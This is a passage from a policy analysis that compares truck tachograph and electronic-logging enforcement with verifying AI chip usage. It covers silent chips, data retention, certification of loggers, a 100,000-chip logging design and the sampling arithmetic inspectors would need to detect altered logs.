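Missing reports are easier to interpret for chips than for trucks. A failed reading on a motorway may have an innocent cause, but a chip stays in one place, its serial number is on a register, and its next message is due at a known time. Shavit would treat an operator's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do. Cankaya similarly notes that if an operator disables equipment that sends inspectors fingerprints of a data centre's traffic, the operator also has to forge its output, or the inspectors will notice the gap.

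Faults still happen, and Cankaya warns that if inspectors treat every one as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy an agreement, but if they excuse every one, cheats will disguise their actions as malfunctions. He recommends testing the system to learn its normal faults and agreeing in advance how investigators will decide whether a missing report was due to error or malice. European truck law makes a related distinction when it punishes a driver for covering the antenna but not for a failed reading. A rule for chips could go further and require the operator to explain missing reports whenever they exceed an agreed rate.

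### What inspectors may keep, and how they get it

Europe's limits on the roadside signal mainly protect drivers. The consolidated tachograph regulation (European Union, 2024) also allows data "other than personal data" to be used, under certain conditions, for purposes besides checking compliance. A similar exception would be dangerous for AI companies, because the hours and scale of a training run are valuable secrets but usually not personal data. A law on chip logs would have to protect commercial information explicitly and stop authorities from passing it to trade negotiators, tax offices or competitors.

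*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends collecting only a limited set of critical information, such as snapshots of a model's weights and whether its training passed a threshold, but not the training data. The list could be even shorter with Shavit's fingerprints, because the operator could then keep the snapshots as well as the training data.

Bernabei and colleagues also expect companies to resist collection that doesn't reveal private information. They cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court could rule, so the dispute didn't settle whether the government could have compelled Apple to help. But the largest American AI companies had already volunteered to share some safety information when the paper was written. Bernabei and colleagues thought politics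 was a bigger obstacle than technology.

Europe's three-hour deletion rule would have to change for AI chips, because inspectors must keep a fingerprint for as long as they may want to check the record behind it. Cankaya wants them to be able to re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool tools that didn't exist when he cheated. Fingerprints are fairly harmless to keep. Activity figures are more sensitive, but an authority could delete them much sooner.

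As with tachographs, a signature on a chip's log would let the operator choose how to deliver it. Another lesson, from American ELD rules, is to standardise a few delivery methods that every inspectorate can use. But a method that is safe for a signed trucking log may be too risky for a chip log, because a signature doesn't stop anyone from reading the log. Encryption helps, but specialists disagree about whether it is enough. Harack and colleagues would send encrypted data to a neutral data centre, whereas Cankaya wants no confidential data to leave the site, even encrypted.

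### Who approves the recorder?

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices (ELDs), which let substandard ones onto the register. In Canada, outside bodies certify the devices, and the national accreditation council first checks those bodies, according to Transport Canada's *Questions and Answers on Electronic Logging Devices (ELDs)*. Two bodies had passed that check when the department wrote the document. The same arrangement could work for chips within one country. It would also have to cover software updates, because the chipmaker writes the firmware that does the logging and can change it after certification.

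CCJ's *The growing challenge of shared risk in ELDs and Chameleon ELDs* lists drivers, their back offices and now even manufacturers as potential cheats. Shavit considers the similar possibility that a chipmaker and an operator collude to hide a way of switching off a chip's log. A domestic laboratory might find this hidden method, but a foreign inspector would have to trust both the laboratory and the chip it tested. According to Cankaya, researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. This left the circuit's layout unchanged, and the sabotage would have been hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

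Cankaya therefore advises against trying to build a complex chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes an alternative, in which processors that the two sides don't jointly trust check each other's fingerprints of the data centre's traffic. In Cankaya's version, a glass splitter copies the light in a fibre-optic cable. The inspector's device computes a fingerprint from one copy, and the operator computes it again to make sure the device sends nothing else. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope, because it contains no electronics. Trucking never needed this arrangement, in which two parties check each other instead of relying on a trusted approver.

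### Differences that weaken the analogy

Trucks have to use public roads, where an officer can find one that its owner never declared, whereas an undeclared chip can stay in a private building for its whole working life. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale AI development needs so much equipment that the equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. That scale helps inspectors find a large data centre, but not a thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes locating chips through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring the factories, and then tracking them with cameras or functions on the chips. For trucks, number plates and traffic police already do much of this locating and tracking.

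Inspectors also have a weaker legal claim to enter AI data centres. American courts allow truck inspections without a warrant partly because trucking is a closely regulated industry. These data centres don't have the same history of regulation, so a court might require a warrant.

The stakes are also far higher for AI chips. A falsified trucking log usually hides a few hours of driving, which is a serious but temporary danger, and a fine the next month may still stop the driver from doing it again. A falsified chip log could hide the training of a complete model. Shavit notes that someone could then copy the model's weights undetected and run it on consumer hardware, so catching the falsification later might not undo the harm.

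Higher stakes also make deterrence harder. Cankaya uses a standard rule, according to which cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a haulier gains €100 from a hidden trip and risks a €2,500 fine. A detection rate of 5% is enough, because the expected penalty is €125. If a company gains €1 billion from a hidden training run, even 95% detection requires a penalty of more than €1.05 billion. (These amounts are invented.)

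An inspector who reads a trucking log may learn a haulier's routes and customers, but a detailed chip log could reveal methods that were very expensive to develop. Cankaya proposes examining the log without letting the inspector read it. The inspector picks records, and the operator enters them into an isolated room on the site. At least three sets of computers there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the records against the fingerprints and repeat the computation. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree, and it shows only whether the records passed. Nothing this elaborate exists for trucks, where an officer simply reads the file.

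Lastly, the cheat may be a state in the case of AI chips. European police check private hauliers, and the national authorities that issue tachograph certificates have little reason to help a haulier forge its logs. In an agreement on AI, the government that certifies the chips could order its companies to break the rules. It could also regard the monitoring as an attack. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, discusses the American Chip Security Act alongside the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s to give its agents access to encrypted communications. The arms control treaties that Shavit cites are a better precedent for this problem than trucks. Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles because it wanted to be certain that the United States was observing the same limits.

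### A hybrid design for 100,000 chips

A regulator could combine the lessons that carry over into one system. The following design is for a commercial site whose government wants to detect hidden training runs. Its figures are assumptions, not measurements:

- The site has 100,000 registered chips.
- Each chip sends the authority a status message of 200 bytes every minute, whether it is busy or idle.
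- Each chip produces a full log of 1 kilobyte (1,000 bytes) per second, which the operator stores on the site.
- Inspectors visit every 90 days and examine a random sample of chips.

The message could include a fingerprint of the last minute's log, which Europe's roadside signal doesn't have. One possible layout uses exactly 200 bytes:

| Content of the status message | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Chip identity | 8 |
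| Time | 8 |
| Running number of the message | 8 |
| Operations in the last minute | 8 |
| Warning flags | 8 |
| Fingerprint of the last minute's log | 32 |
| Signature on the identity, time, running number and fingerprint | 64 |
| Signature on the whole message | 64 |

With two signatures, the authority can delete the sensitive activity figures after each inspection and still prove which chip sent the fingerprint. Because the chip sends a message every minute, the timing of the messages doesn't reveal when the chip was busy.

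A day has 1,440 minutes, so the messages total 200 × 1,440 × 100,000 bytes, or 28.8 gigabytes (GB). A day has 86,400 seconds, so the full logs total 1,000 × 86,400 × 100,000 bytes, or 8.64 terabytes (TB), 300 times as much.

| | One chip | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Status messages, 1 day | 288 kB | 28.8 GB |
| Full log, 1 day | 86.4 MB | 8.64 TB |
| Full log, 90 days | 7.8 GB | 778 TB |

Sending the status messages takes an average of only 2.7 megabits per second. If a site has no internet connection, its operator could hand over a day's messages on a USB stick. A large data centre could also send the full logs, which need 800 megabits per second, but the operator should keep them on site because they are confidential.

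Older driver cards held no more days of data than the interval between downloads, so a late download could lose records. Storage is cheap enough for AI chips to avoid this problem. Keeping 180 days of logs instead of 90 takes another 7.8 GB per chip and leaves a wide margin for late inspections.

The rule on silent chips has to allow for network faults. If one message in 10,000 gets lost, 14,400 go missing every day. Each chip could store unsent messages and resend them later, since a full day's backlog is only 288 kB. One silent chip can't do much harm in 24 hours, because at the assumed speed it performs less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁵ operations needed for a forbidden run. But if all the chips went silent together, they could almost complete such a run in that time. The authority should therefore give a single silent chip a day to reconnect, but call the operator immediately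 if, say, 1% of the site's chips stop reporting.

At each inspection, the inspectors would do the following:

1. They draw the sample at random and add any chips whose messages looked suspicious.
2. They check each chip's serial number and look for physical tampering.
3. They compute the fingerprints of the stored log again and compare them with those the authority received.
4. They compare the log with an independent measurement, such as power use.
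5. They check the record of connections to find out which chips worked together, and ask the operator to account for large training runs.

Comparing fingerprints reveals any change the operator made to the log after sending the message, but not whether the log was false from the start, perhaps because someone had tampered with the counters. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware and compare measurements to detect that.

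### How large must the sample be?

Suppose 1% of the chips, or 1,000, have altered logs, and an examination always reveals the alteration. If inspectors examine 299 chips chosen at random, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The inspectors therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered log, and they read 2.3 TB instead of 778 TB.

The size of the site hardly matters. If 1% of a million chips had altered logs, inspectors would still need a sample of about 299. The share of altered logs matters much more:

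| Altered logs | Chance that a sample of 299 finds one | Sample needed for 95% | Time these chips need for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | 299 | 116 days |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,950 | 3.2 years |
| 10 (0.01%) | 3% | About 25,900 | 32 years |

As the last column suggests, an operator who alters fewer logs also has less hidden computing power. A hundred chips would need more than three years for the forbidden run, and inspectors would visit twelve times in that time. Each visit has only a 26% chance of finding an altered log, but together they have a 97% chance if the same chips stay in use and each visit has a new random sample. Similarly, in Shavit's model, using fewer chips for longer raises the chance of escape by less than five percentage points, because inspectors sample each chip more often.

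Small training runs are harder to catch. If the legal limit were 10²⁴ operations, a hundred chips could reach it in 116 days, and the one or two quarterly visits in that time would probably miss them. Shavit estimates that if an operator had 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 60 a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, 771 for a run of just under 10²⁵, and 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. His method differs slightly, because he samples chips to look for occasional snapshots of a model rather than altered logs.

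The workload is manageable for large runs. Checking 299 chips on each of four visits a year makes 1,196 examinations. Shavit assumes one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so the site would need slightly more than one full-time inspector. For ten million faster chips worldwide, he estimates 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Neither estimate includes the search for undeclared chips, and Cankaya's method of repeating the computation would need more equipment.

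An operator could also spread the alterations over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that small or medium-sized sites, with about 5,000 chips each, could train a large model together. Suppose a company has ten sites with 100,000 chips each and alters 100 logs at every site. Inspectors who sample 299 chips at one site have a 26% chance of finding an alteration. Sampling 299 chips at each of the ten sites raises the chance to 95%. A government could also divide the work among several companies, so Shavit suggests that international inspectors treat all operators as one.

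These figures assume that an examination reveals every alteration. If it reveals only half of them, inspectors must examine 598 chips instead of 299 for the same 95% chance. If a hidden flaw in the firmware lets every false log pass, they will find nothing even if they examine all 100,000.

### What if the operator can predict the sample?

An operator who knows in advance which 299 chips inspectors will check can alter only the logs of other chips, which reduces the chance of detection from 95% to zero. If the operator knows 269 of the 299, the chance is 26%, because only the other 30 could include an altered log. If inspectors always visit the same building, the operator can put the chips with altered logs in another one, and a larger sample from the usual building won't detect them.

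Having the fingerprints before drawing the sample gives the authority some protection, because the operator can't go back and write a better log for the chosen chips. Cankaya also proposes capturing everything first and picking random samples afterwards.

The operator may also distrust the draw, because an inspector could pretend to choose at random while picking the chips with the most valuable secrets. To prevent this, both sides can choose together. Each writes down a secret number and gives the other a fingerprint of it, then they reveal the numbers and add them. If the operator chose 61,204 and the inspector 72,951, the sum is 134,155. They subtract 100,000 and examine chip 34,155. Neither side can control the result, because each had to commit to its number before seeing the other's. In practice, they would use much longer numbers, so that nobody could guess them from the fingerprints,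 and have a computer use one sum to select all 299 chips.

Physical tampering is still a problem, because fingerprints can't stop an operator from replacing a damaged seal or reconnecting a sensor before a visit. An operator who learns the chip numbers a week ahead has that week to repair those 299 chips. The inspectors should therefore draw the numbers after they arrive, then go straight to the chips.
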